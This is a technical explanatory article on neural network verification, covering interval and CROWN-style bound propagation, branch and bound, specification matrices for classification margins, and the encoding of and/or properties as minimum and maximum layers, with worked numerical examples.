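# Encoding the properties to be verified as extra layers of a neural network

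## What bound-based verifiers compute, and why properties are rewritten for them

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Such proofs matter because tiny, deliberate changes to an image can change a classifier's answer, and because engineers want to use networks in aircraft, cars and power systems, where certification calls for guarantees.

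Most leading verifiers produce such proofs by computing bounds, which are numbers that the network's output provably never falls below or rises above. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU-based tools of this kind again performed best in the field's yearly contest. However, a requirement is seldom stated in terms of a single number. For example, "The aircraft must either hold its course or keep turning gently left" contains an "or", and checking it requires comparing several outputs. The common solution is to add layers to the end of the network that compute a single number from the ordinary outputs, chosen so that the number is negative exactly when the requirement fails. The network and the requirement then form one larger network, and a bound on its one output can prove that the requirement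 holds.

### The problem, on a network with two hidden neurons

Verifying a property of a network f means proving that f(x) satisfies a given condition for every x in a set C of allowed inputs. Usually C is a box, which gives each coordinate of x its own range. The difficulty comes from the activation functions, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without ReLUs, such a network would be a linear function, and linear programming could determine whether the property holds. With them, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, as *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved, so every known method is slow on some cases.

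Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(2x) + 0.25

The property to verify is that f(x) is never negative. A plot shows that f stays at 0.25 until x = −0.5, rises to 1.25 at x = 0 and remains there. Its minimum is 0.25, so the property holds. Nobody can plot a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to work from the layers.

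### Intervals, linear relaxations and the backward pass

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, passes a range of values through each layer in turn. With x in [−1, 1], the first neuron's input 2x + 1 lies in [−1, 3] and the second's, 2x, lies in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, the two values lie in [0, 3] and [0, 2]. The lowest output consistent with those ranges is 0 − 2 + 0.25 = −1.75, which is far below the true minimum because it combines the first neuron's smallest value with the second's largest, and no single x produces both. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) acknowledged that interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but found that a suitable training loss makes a network adapt until the bounds are tight.

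Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. They use a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from l to u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is already linear on that range. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called "unstable", and the tightest linear enclosure of its output h is the triangle given by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) builds a solver around this triangle. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), needs only one line on each side. For an unstable ReLU, it keeps the triangle's upper edge and replaces the two lower edges with a single line, h ≥ αz. Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives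 a valid bound, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. In the example f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25, where h₁ and h₂ are the two ReLU values. A lower bound on f needs a lower line for h₁, which enters with a plus sign, and an upper line for h₂, which enters with a minus sign. Those lines are h₁ ≥ α(2x + 1) and h₂ ≤ x + 1. Substituting them and collecting terms gives

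f(x) ≥ (2α − 1)x + α − 0.75.

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum over the box lies at an end point and can be found in one step. In a deeper network, the verifier keeps rewriting each layer's values in terms of the previous layer's until it reaches the input, choosing the upper or lower line by the sign of each coefficient.

| Method, with x anywhere in [−1, 1] | Lower bound on f |
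|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.75 |
| Backward pass, α = 1 | −0.75 |
| Backward pass, α = 0.5 | −0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 |

Here, α = 0.5 gives the best bound, −0.25, and a linear programming solver that uses the whole triangle gets the same value. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that, in general, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if both use the same ranges for the hidden neurons. The paper's method, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient steps and tightens those ranges at the same time. A linear program leaves the ranges fixed, so α-CROWN can find a tighter bound.

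Xu, Shi and colleagues, in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended the backward pass from plain layered networks to any computation graph, that is, any function written as a network of elementary operations. Each operation needs only its own linear relaxation. A tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, lists multiplication, division, sine, maximum and softmax among the operations that α,β-CROWN, the contest's winner, can handle. This generality makes it possible to add extra layers, because the verifier handles them like any other operations.

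Each pass computes a bound on a single number. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the pass for output j begins with a vector that has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Software can process many such vectors through the network in parallel, but each yields a separate bound. The resulting bounds contain no information about how the outputs vary together.

### Failed proofs, false properties and branching

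The bound of −0.25 leaves the property undecided. It is true that f(x) is always at least 0 and false that it is always at least 0.5, since f(−1) = 0.25, but the bound is below both thresholds, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Only a counterexample, a concrete input that breaks the condition, shows that a property is false. A verifier that can stop with an inconclusive bound is called incomplete.

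Branch and bound continues by dividing the problem into cases, here by splitting the example at x = 0. On the left half, the second ReLU is always off and the first ReLU's output is never negative, so f ≥ 0.25. On the right half, both ReLUs are always on, so f = (2x + 1) − 2x + 0.25 = 1.25. The property holds on both halves, so it is proved. Interval bounds would still fail on the right half, where they give 1 − 2 + 0.25 = −0.75 even though f is linear there. Splitting removes the error from relaxing ReLUs, but it does much less to reduce the error from ignoring that two neurons share an input.

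*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general algorithm, which repeatedly picks a case, splits it, bounds the parts and discards every part whose lower bound is already high enough. The version that Li and colleagues describe first runs a quick gradient-based search for counterexamples, then computes bounds once without splitting, and only then branches, processing tens of thousands of cases at once on the GPU. The answer is "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown".

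A verifier can split the input box, as above, or split on the state of a neuron. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies the technique to feedback systems, notes that when a verifier splits on neurons, simple bound propagation treats each neuron on its own and cannot use the condition that defines the case. In the example, splitting on both neurons gives four cases, one of which requires both 2x + 1 < 0 and 2x ≥ 0. No x satisfies both, but a bound that ignores these conditions takes h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2x, allows x to be as large as 1 and returns −1.75. No neurons are left to split, so the verifier cannot finish the proof, even though the case contains no inputs. Xu and colleagues pointed out in *Fast and Complete* that this makes the whole procedure incomplete, and used a linear programming solver to rule out empty cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead added the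 conditions to the bound itself, each with an adjustable multiplier β ≥ 0. In the empty case above, adding 1 × (2x + 1), which is negative whenever the condition holds, turns −2x + 0.25 into 1.25, which is enough to verify the case.

With such repairs the method is complete, meaning that with unlimited time and exact arithmetic it always finds a proof or a counterexample. Results from the 2026 contest suggest how much branching helps in practice. On the 3,373 problems in the regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, found 1,007 counterexamples but proved only 544 properties. Branching does not explain the whole gap, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and on fewer benchmarks. Even with branching, a verifier can run out of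 time. With 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems undecided, although the networks had been trained to be verifiable. For one network, the share was above 14%. The arithmetic is not exact either, and Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a point extremely close to the boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on details of how the computer runs the network.

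### How a logical solver treats the same property

An older family of tools uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which take a formula built from simple statements, such as 2a + b ≤ 3, joined by "and", "or" and "not" in any arrangement. A search procedure chooses which statements to treat as true, and an arithmetic procedure checks whether any real numbers are consistent with that choice. If none are, the search goes back and tries another choice. An "or" in the property needs no translation because the search can branch on it.

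Each ReLU is also an "or" (on or off), so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to postpone splitting into these cases for as long as possible. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Reluplex solved all eight simple queries in at most 93 seconds each, while the general SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none within four hours.

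The further ACAS Xu properties show what engineers want to state. Each network scores five manoeuvres and advises the one with the lowest score. One property says that in a certain input region, either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" must have the lowest score. Written out, this is an "or" of two statements, each an "and" of four comparisons. Reluplex found a violation after 116,697 splits and about 11 hours. Reluplex timed out on another property, which says that neither strong turn ever has the lowest score when vertical separation is large.

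Logical solvers and bound-based ones can both split cases. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Ehlers's solver are both special cases of branch and bound, with the same splits on ReLUs. They also observed that earlier work had in practice broken a property with several "or"s into separate queries. NeuralSAT is a hybrid that combines bounds with the conflict learning of SMT solvers. It proved 1,639 properties in the 2026 contest, the third-highest count, though the organisers also counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples against it. The difference that matters here is how a solver represents the logic of the property. An SMT solver keeps it in a formula alongside the network, whereas a method that only computes a bound on one number has no natural place for it.

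### Moving the property into the network

Bounding each output separately and checking the condition afterwards can fail to prove a true property, even when the bounds are exact. Suppose the example network had two outputs, y₁ = ReLU(2x + 1) + 0.25 and y₂ = ReLU(2x), and the property were y₁ ≥ y₂. The exact ranges, [0.25, 3.25] and [0, 2], overlap, so they do not show whether the property holds. Splitting at zero does not separate them either, since the ranges on the right half are [1.25, 3.25] and [0, 2]. Adding a final layer that computes y₁ − y₂ makes the output f, for which the same split was enough.

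Ehlers suggested the general idea in 2017. The formal problem statement allowed only linear constraints joined by "and", but Ehlers remarked that arbitrary Boolean combinations could be encoded in the network's own structure, with an additional output neuron whose value is at least zero exactly when the property is fulfilled. Ehlers's solver searched for an input that satisfies the condition, so the condition would normally describe a violation. A bound-based verifier instead encodes the desired behaviour and tries to prove that the new output is never negative. A property in this form is called a compiled property.

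In the same year, Bunel and colleagues described how to encode properties as layers. A linear condition c·y ≥ b on the outputs y becomes one layer with weights c and bias −b, and several such conditions give several rows of weights, called a specification matrix. Max-pooling layers encode "and" and "or". They acknowledged that this step does not make the problem any easier to solve, but it lets a single procedure handle a complicated property. Later papers hardly discuss the step. Wang and colleagues remark only that the specification can be seen as an output layer and merged into the network. That is enough for a single linear condition, because a linear layer needs no relaxation, but richer conditions add operations that do need one.

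The first of two tests for a compiled property is therefore whether it means the same as the original. The new output must be non-negative when the condition holds and negative when it fails, for every combination of outputs the network can produce, including ties, where "greater than" and "at least" differ. If the new output is sometimes negative when the condition holds, proofs remain valid but some true properties become unprovable. If it is sometimes non-negative when the condition fails, the verifier can certify a false property.

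And can it still be proved? Preserving the meaning does not guarantee this, because bounds depend on how a function is written down. The example network computes exactly the same function as

1.25 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x + 1)).

For this version, plain intervals give a lower bound of 0.25, which is the true minimum, without relaxation or splitting, compared with −1.75 for the original version. Two encodings of the same property can differ in the same way. With the worse encoding, branch and bound must then tighten the bound, and it may run out of time.

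## Classification margins and the specification matrix

Researchers most often verify that a classifier keeps giving the same answer. If a network correctly labels a photograph as a cat, they may check that no small change to the pixels makes another label win. According to the documentation of TorchLean, a library with verification tools, the usual output condition is that the true class's score minus another class's score must not be negative. This difference is called a margin. Margins are the easiest conditions to compile because they need only a linear layer, but a verifier can still lose much precision if it applies that layer at the wrong time.

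### One row for each competitor

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores, or logits, and answers with the class that has the highest one. Class y wins if z_y − z_j ≥ 0 for each of the K − 1 other classes j, counting a tie as a win. With four classes, "class 2 always wins" becomes three margins:

| Margin | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | Bias, if class 2 must win by m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ − z₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −m |
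| z₂ − z₃ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −m |
| z₂ − z₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −m |

The three rows of coefficients form the specification matrix C, and multiplying C by the scores gives the margins. The last column covers a stricter property, in which class 2 must lead every other class by at least m. The verifier can either subtract m inside the layer or compare the bound on the plain margin with m. Both methods are equally tight, because adding a constant to a function shifts its bounds by the same constant.

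The size of m is hard to interpret without information about the network, because multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any of the answers. It is easier to interpret if the network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Class 2 is then e^m times as probable as a competitor it leads by m, so a lead of about 2.3 makes it ten times as probable.

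α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, the open-source library that Xu and colleagues released with their work on computation graphs. The library's main function, compute_bounds, takes an optional argument C, which auto_LiRPA's *API Usage* describes as an additional linear layer, usually one that maps logits to margins. C is a three-dimensional array whose axes are the inputs in the batch, the rows of the specification matrix and the network's outputs. The matrix above therefore has the shape 1 × 3 × 4 for one image and 100 × 3 × 4 for a hundred, and each image can have its own required class. In a typical call, CTRAIN's *crown* module builds C from the correct labels and by default requests only lower bounds, because the property sets no upper limit on a margin.

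The rows mean the same as the original property, but they are easy to write down incorrectly. Xu and colleagues print the matrix as e_y1ᵀ − I, where e_y is a column with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere, 1 is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix. With four classes and y = 2, the first row of that matrix gives −z₁ instead of z₂ − z₁. The surrounding text makes it clear that they meant 1e_yᵀ − I. Row y of the corrected matrix compares the required class with itself, so it is all zeros and its bound is always 0. A verifier that requires every bound to be above 0 could never finish the proof unless somebody deletes that row.

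Conventions also differ between tools. ModelVerification's *Input-Output Specification* orders the array as rows, outputs, batch, and reverses the inequality, expecting conditions of the form Az − b ≤ 0. A user who copied C into it unchanged would be asking the verifier to prove that class 2 never beats any competitor. The treatment of ties varies too. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, state the property as f(x) ≥ 0 but count it as proved only when the lower bound is above 0, whereas Li and colleagues require F(x) > 0 from the start. The difference matters only if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

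### Merging the rows with the last layer

Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, and the last layer computes z₁ = 5h + 1 and z₂ = 5h. Class 1 leads by 1 for every h. A verifier that bounds the scores separately computes the exact ranges, [1, 6] for z₁ and [0, 5] for z₂, but loses the fact that both scores depend on the same h, so its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 5 = −4. If the verifier first multiplies the row (1, −1) into the last layer, the two 5h terms cancel, leaving 0·h + 1, whose lower bound is exactly 1.

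The same step works for any network that ends in a linear layer. If that layer computes Wh + b, a condition with coefficients c and constant d becomes a single row with coefficients Wᵀc and constant cᵀb + d, which acts directly on the last hidden values. Gowal and colleagues call this eliding the last layer. They showed that it gives interval bounds that are never looser than those obtained by bounding the scores first.

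The weights determine how much tighter the merged bound is. Suppose a hidden value has a range of half-width r and enters the required class's score with weight p and the competitor's with weight q. Bounding the scores separately lowers the margin's bound by (|p| + |q|)r, whereas the merged row lowers it by |p − q|r. Merging therefore raises the bound by 2r·min(|p|, |q|) if p and q have the same sign, and leaves it unchanged if they have opposite signs. In the example, r is 0.5 and both weights are 5, so merging raises the bound by 5, from −4 to 1.

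CROWN merges the layers automatically if it starts from C. Without a specification, it starts from the identity matrix, which has one row for each score. Passing C to compute_bounds makes it start from C instead. The first backward step then multiplies C by W, which loses no precision. With four classes and 100 neurons in the last hidden layer, C is 3 × 4 and W is 4 × 100, so their product is 3 × 100 and the calculation no longer uses the individual scores.

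Multiplying the specification matrix into the output layer gives each neuron a single combined coefficient in the margin, so the verifier uses one linear bound for an unstable neuron that raises both scores. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, it uses the neuron's lower linear bound for the required class and its upper one for the competitor, as though the neuron could have two values at once.

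The basic call in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* passes no C and returns a lower and an upper bound for every output. Those bounds are valid, but subtracting one output's bound from another's gives the loose bound on the margin again. The table compares the approaches on the 5h example and on the two-output network from the previous section, where y₁ = ReLU(2x + 1) + 0.25, y₂ = ReLU(2x) and x lies in [−1, 1]. The CROWN figures use the best slopes.

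| Lower bound on the margin | z₁ − z₂ | y₁ − y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, scores bounded separately | −4 | −1.75 |
| Intervals, merged row | 1 | −1.75 |
| CROWN, scores bounded separately | −4 | −1.75 |
| CROWN, merged row | 1 | −0.25 |
| True minimum | 1 | 0.25 |

Merging does not tighten the interval bounds in the second network because y₁ and y₂ share the input x but no hidden neuron. It does tighten the bounds from the backward pass, which traces both scores back to x.

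Branching can make up for a missing merge, but the number of subproblems soon becomes unmanageable. If h is itself the input, cutting [0, 1] into n equal parts raises the separate bound to 1 − 5/n, so six parts are enough to make it positive. With ten such inputs, each adding 5hᵢ to both scores, the separate bound starts at −49, and a box passes only if its ten side lengths add up to less than 0.2. Covering the input space takes about 10¹⁷ such boxes, while the merged row still gives a bound of 1 without any splitting. Splitting on neuron states doesn't help here because there are no unstable neurons.

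### The effect on interval training

Gowal and colleagues introduced the merging step in 2018 to improve training, and measured its effect. Their method trains a network on its worst-case scores, with the required class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. In the 5h example, these scores would be 1 and 5, but no value of h produces both. Merging the last layer removes that exaggeration from the training loss.

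The comparison used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and let every pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are upper bounds on the error rate under such changes, computed with intervals, and each is the median of ten training runs.

| Network | Softplus loss, without → with merging | Cross-entropy loss, without → with merging |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09% → 26.21% | 25.67% → 24.94% |
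| Medium | 20.24% → 19.96% | 18.10% → 18.02% |
| Large | 18.32% → 18.03% | 16.39% → 16.33% |

The step noticeably helped the small network but barely helped the large one. Gowal and colleagues attribute this difference to large networks' greater capacity to adapt to interval bounds. The formula for the gain suggests that one way to adapt is to give competing scores weights of opposite sign, which leaves little to cancel.

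The small differences do not show that a verifier can skip the merge, because all the error rates in the table, including those labelled "without", come from a final check that merged the last layer. The experiment measures what merging adds during training, not how many proofs would fail if the final check omitted it. A verifier also has to work with the network it is given, and most networks were not trained with interval bounds.

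### Joining conditions with "and"

All three margins for class 2 must be non-negative for every input. This is the same as requiring each margin on its own to be non-negative for every input, so the verifier can bound each row separately and check the smallest lower bound, without an extra layer to join the margins. If the lower bounds are 2.1, 0.4 and −0.3, the first two rows are verified and only the third needs further work. A counterexample to any one row refutes the whole property.

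The verifier can bound each row of the specification matrix separately without changing the property, because the smallest of the rows' true minimums is the true minimum of the smallest margin. A final layer that computed the smallest margin would express the same property, but the verifier would have to relax that layer, which can loosen the bound, as the next section shows. Separate rows also let α-CROWN choose different slopes for each margin, and the best slopes for bounding the margin over class 1 may be poor ones for class 4.

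The software's settings have to match this logic. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the optimiser by default optimises the sum of the bounds over all rows and all inputs in the batch. This is harmless as long as each row has its own slopes, since raising the sum then means raising each bound. A separate setting controls early stopping, and by default no value of the bounds triggers it. Of the ready-made alternatives, only stop_criterion_min suits an "and", because it requires the smallest bound over the rows to exceed a threshold. The others use the mean, the maximum or the sum. With bounds of 5, 5 and −1, all three are positive, so with a threshold of 0 the optimiser would stop while the third margin was still unproved.

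A required margin m can serve as the threshold. It is passed to compute_bounds as the argument decision_thresh, which makes α-CROWN concentrate on the cases whose bounds have not yet passed the threshold. In the Python interface that Li and colleagues describe, users write an inequality on the outputs instead of the specification matrix C, and α,β-CROWN turns it into a bound to compare with 0. One of their examples requires an output to stay below 0.000001, although the underlying theory requires a value below zero. This tolerance is a negative required margin, and it weakens the property slightly.

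### The cost of each row

Extra rows of C add little computation to interval bounds, because all rows use the same ranges for the last hidden layer and only the final multiplication grows with the number of classes. In a backward pass, however, each row has its own coefficients at every layer. According to Xu and colleagues, computing the margins of K classes this way takes K times as long as an ordinary run of the network, even when intervals supply the ranges of the hidden neurons.

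With ten classes, bounding the margins seldom takes up most of the computation. CROWN needs a hidden neuron's range before it can relax that neuron, and Zhou and colleagues note that hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs in the property by several orders of magnitude. Existing verifiers therefore compute the hidden ranges once, keep them fixed while branching and focus on the final layer. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that recomputing the ranges can take 10 seconds for each case, compared with 0.3 seconds for re-evaluating stored linear bounds on a smaller box. Every row of C uses the same hidden ranges, so bounding nine margins adds little to the computation already done for thousands of neurons.

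With a thousand classes, storing all 999 rows of coefficients in full for a layer with 65,536 neurons takes about 260 megabytes at the usual 4 bytes per number. That is manageable for one case, but verifying a thousand cases in parallel would take about 260 gigabytes for that layer alone.

Training reaches this limit early because it needs the margins for a whole batch of images at every step. Xu and colleagues measured the time and memory this takes on four GPUs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a ResNeXt network took 133 seconds per pass through the data with margin bounds and 15 seconds in ordinary training, and its memory use rose from 4.7 to 43.7 gigabytes. Two of the four networks they tried ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, and all four did on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, even though the batches were less than half the size. To avoid this, they bounded the training loss as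 a single number. This technique, called loss fusion and discussed in the section on softmax, is essential at 200 or 1,000 classes according to auto_LiRPA's *Examples* page.

A verifier checking a trained network has more options. It can process the rows in groups, which saves memory but takes longer, and it can drop the row for every competing class that a quick first bound has already ruled out. With a thousand classes, most usually score far below the top class, so few rows may be left when branching starts.

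### What a matrix alone can express

A specification matrix with biases can express any finite list of linear inequalities joined by "and". The permitted outputs form a convex polyhedron, a region with flat sides and no dents. Many useful properties fit this description. Keeping a controller's output between two limits takes two rows, and keeping the average of several outputs below a ceiling takes one. Requiring a complete ranking of K classes takes only K − 1 rows, since the comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply all the others.

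The specification matrix can also express equalities, but they are nearly impossible to prove. "Output 1 always equals output 2" becomes two rows, z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ − z₁ ≥ 0. If the property is true, both differences are always 0, so the verifier has to find their minimums exactly. A tool that requires a bound strictly above 0 cannot succeed even with exact minimums. In practice, engineers have to allow a tolerance and prove that the difference stays within it.

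Some other conditions cannot be expressed by a matrix of any size. The outputs that a matrix permits form a convex region, which contains the midpoint of any two of its points. With three classes, the scores (3, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2) both satisfy "class 1 or class 2 wins", but class 3 wins at their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5, 2). The outputs permitted by this condition therefore do not form a convex region, and the same is true of "class 3 never wins" and of most conditions that contain an "or". A matrix also cannot express the condition that a softmax probability exceeds a fixed threshold when there are three or more classes, because the boundary of that region is curved and a finite number of flat sides cannot reproduce it.

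ModelVerification can express an "or" by adding a flag to the matrix of a linear specification. The flag marks the set as a complement, which means the outputs must stay outside the polyhedron. The numbers in the matrix are unchanged, but an output now satisfies the property if it breaks at least one of the inequalities. The verifier can still prove the property by bounding each row separately if all outputs break the same inequality. If some outputs break only one inequality and the rest break only another, no bound on a single row over the whole input set can prove the property.

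## And/or conditions as minimum and maximum layers

Suppose a property joins two statements, called clauses, with an "or", and different clauses hold on different inputs. A verifier can represent each clause by a number that is non-negative exactly when the clause holds, then append a layer that computes the larger of the two numbers. For an "and", the layer computes the smaller number instead. This translation preserves the meaning of every and/or formula, but a verifier can lose far more precision on a minimum layer than on a maximum layer.

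### From formula to layers

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, spell out how to compile an and/or formula into what they call canonical form. Each inequality becomes a linear layer, as before. An "or" becomes the maximum of its clauses' numbers, and an "and" becomes their minimum. Since min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), linear layers and max-pooling layers are enough for any formula built from linear inequalities. For a verifier that handles only ReLUs, the same operations are

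max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

A maximum or minimum of k numbers takes k − 1 of these ReLUs.

The translation is exact. The maximum of two numbers is non-negative exactly when at least one of them is, and the minimum is non-negative exactly when both are. Applying these two facts from the innermost brackets outwards shows that the final number is non-negative exactly when the whole formula holds, whatever the network's outputs are.

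Only "not" needs care, because the opposite of a ≥ 0 is −a > 0, and a layer that computes −a and accepts zero would wrongly accept a = 0. The translation is exact if the inequalities left after moving every "not" inwards are all strict or all non-strict, and the final test is of the same kind. The 2017 version of the paper uses ≥ in its basic inequality and the 2020 version uses >, and both are exact if the final test matches.

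The same formula can produce very different layers. Recall the ACAS Xu property that either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" has the lowest of five scores. Call these two scores s₁ and s₂. Translated word for word, the property is the maximum of two minimums of four differences each, which takes seven ReLUs. But it holds exactly when each of the other three scores is at least as high as the smaller of s₁ and s₂, which gives three conditions joined by "and":

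sⱼ − s₂ + ReLU(s₂ − s₁) ≥ 0, for j = 3, 4, 5.

All three conditions share one ReLU, and the verifier can bound them as separate rows. This version also contains no minimum layer.

Any and/or formula can take this shape, because "(A and B) or C" means the same as "(A or C) and (B or C)". But the formula may grow, since n pairs of the form "A and B", joined by "or", turn into 2ⁿ rows. The competition's file format leads to the same shape because, according to Ladner and colleagues, each file describes the counterexamples as an "or" of "and"s, so the property is an "and" of "or"s. The verifier can take each "and" in the file separately and prove that its inequalities never all hold at once.

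Bunel and colleagues repeat that converting a property doesn't make it easier to prove, and they call the benefit of a single procedure a "formalism advantage".

### An "or" needs one weighting for all inputs

To bound max(a, b) from below, a backward pass needs a lower line for the ReLU in b + ReLU(a − b). If the sign of a − b can vary, that line is α(a − b), with α between 0 and 1, and the bound becomes

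max(a, b) ≥ αa + (1 − α)b.

The verifier replaces the "or" with a weighted average of its two clauses, using the same weights for every input. With k clauses, the same calculation gives k weights that add up to 1. Without branching, the verifier can therefore prove the property only if some fixed weighted average of the clauses stays non-negative over the whole region. For example, to prove that a strong left turn never has the lowest score, it would need a fixed weighted average of the other four scores that never exceeds the score for strong left.

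Whether the maximum layer helps depends on α. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that CROWN-type methods typically choose a slope of 0 or 1. With either value, the average is just one of the clauses, so using the maximum layer proves nothing that a single row would not. The layer becomes useful when the verifier searches for intermediate slopes, as α-CROWN does.

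Even the best slope can fail on an easy property. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

g₁ = 1 − 3·ReLU(x) and g₂ = 1 − 3·ReLU(−x).

The property is "g₁ ≥ 0 or g₂ ≥ 0". If x is positive, g₂ is 1, and if x is negative, g₁ is 1, so the larger of the two is always 1. However, g₁ falls to −2 at x = 1, and g₂ falls to −2 at x = −1. A weighted average with weight α on g₁ and 1 − α on g₂ equals 1 − 3α at x = 1 and 3α − 2 at x = −1. Increasing α lowers the first value and raises the second, so the best choice is α = 0.5, where both are −0.5. CROWN's lines for the two hidden ReLUs also give −0.5. If the verifier splits the input at x = 0, it can put all the weight on g₂ in the right half and on g₁ in the left half. Both bounds are then 1, which proves the property.

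Plotting the pairs (g₁, g₂) shows where −0.5 comes from. As x goes from 1 to −1, the pair moves from (−2, 1) to (1, 1) and then to (1, −2). This L-shaped path never enters the quadrant where both numbers are negative. But a weighted average of g₁ and g₂ has the same minimum on the path as on its convex hull, the triangle with those three corners. This triangle contains (−0.5, −0.5), the midpoint between the two ends of the path.

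The same holds for any network. By the minimax theorem, if the verifier can bound every weighted average exactly, its best result is the smallest value of max(a, b) on the convex hull of the pairs the network can produce. The previous section used a midpoint to show that no matrix can express "class 1 or class 2 wins". A maximum layer can express it, but without branching the verifier can prove it only if it also holds at all such midpoints. Many useful "or" conditions pass this test. For instance, if a network's scores change little over the region, the pairs may cover a small area well away from the forbidden quadrant.

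### An "and" can become harder to prove

The previous section recommended bounding the clauses of an "and" as separate rows. A minimum layer has the same meaning but can give a much worse bound. Let

a = 2 + x₁ and b = 2 + x₂,

with x₁ and x₂ each between −1 and 1. Bounded separately, both clauses are at least 1, and that is the true minimum of min(a, b).

In b − ReLU(b − a), the ReLU has a minus sign, so the verifier needs an upper line. Its input b − a = x₂ − x₁ ranges from −2 to 2, which gives ReLU(b − a) ≤ (b − a)/2 + 1 and therefore

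min(a, b) ≥ (a + b)/2 − 1.

At x₁ = x₂ = −1 the right-hand side is 0, so the minimum layer lowers the bound from 1 to 0. α-CROWN cannot raise it back to 1 because the upper line has no slope to adjust. If both constants were 1.5 instead of 2, bounding the rows separately would still prove the property, with a bound of 0.5, but the minimum layer would give a bound of −0.5, which does not prove it.

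More clauses loosen CROWN's bound further. Adding c = 2 + x₃ with a second minimum leaves the true value at 1, but the bound drops to −0.8, partly because the first minimum's loose bound widens the range that CROWN computes for the second ReLU.

If a ReLU's input ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its upper line exceeds the ReLU by at most u|l|/(u + |l|). This loss is greatest where the input is 0, which for an "and" is where the two clauses are equal. The loss disappears if one clause is always smaller than the other, and it shrinks as branching narrows the input box.

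Interval arithmetic can give a tighter bound than CROWN here. Software that treats the minimum as a single operation can take the smaller of the two lower bounds, which is 1. If it first rewrites the minimum with a ReLU, interval arithmetic gives 1 − 2 = −1.

So a verifier should split an outer "and" into rows. For an "and" inside an "or", it can either keep the minimum layer, which gives a looser bound, or rearrange the formula, which produces more rows.

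### What a better encoding can achieve

Baader and colleagues proved a limit on how far rearranging the ReLUs can reduce the loss from a minimum layer. They studied the triangle relaxation, the most precise relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, and called a network's analysis precise if the computed lower and upper bounds are exact on every input box. They showed that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers has a precise analysis under this relaxation. Because the maximum is a convex, monotone, piecewise linear function of two variables, finite ReLU networks cannot precisely express that whole class of functions.

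The proof uses the fact that any finite network has a point where x = y with a neighbourhood in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly where x = y. Within that neighbourhood, a linear function plus a single ReLU of x − y can replace the whole network without loosening the triangle bounds. The only such function that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). On the square where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives this function an upper bound of 1.5, although its true maximum is 1.

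The theorem concerns "and" rather than "or" because the upper bound is the one that fails here. Negating an upper bound on max(−a, −b) gives a lower bound on min(a, b).

The words "on every input box" are essential. On the unit square alone, the network

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y))

also computes the maximum, and even plain intervals bound it exactly, between 0 and 1. The outer ReLU cuts off everything above 1. But on the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75, when the true maximum is 0.5. Branch and bound keeps changing the box, so an encoding that suits the original region can become loose on its parts. Finding the right cut-off also requires knowing the exact maximum in advance. If somebody sets it too low, the new network no longer computes the same function, and a proof about it may be false for the original.

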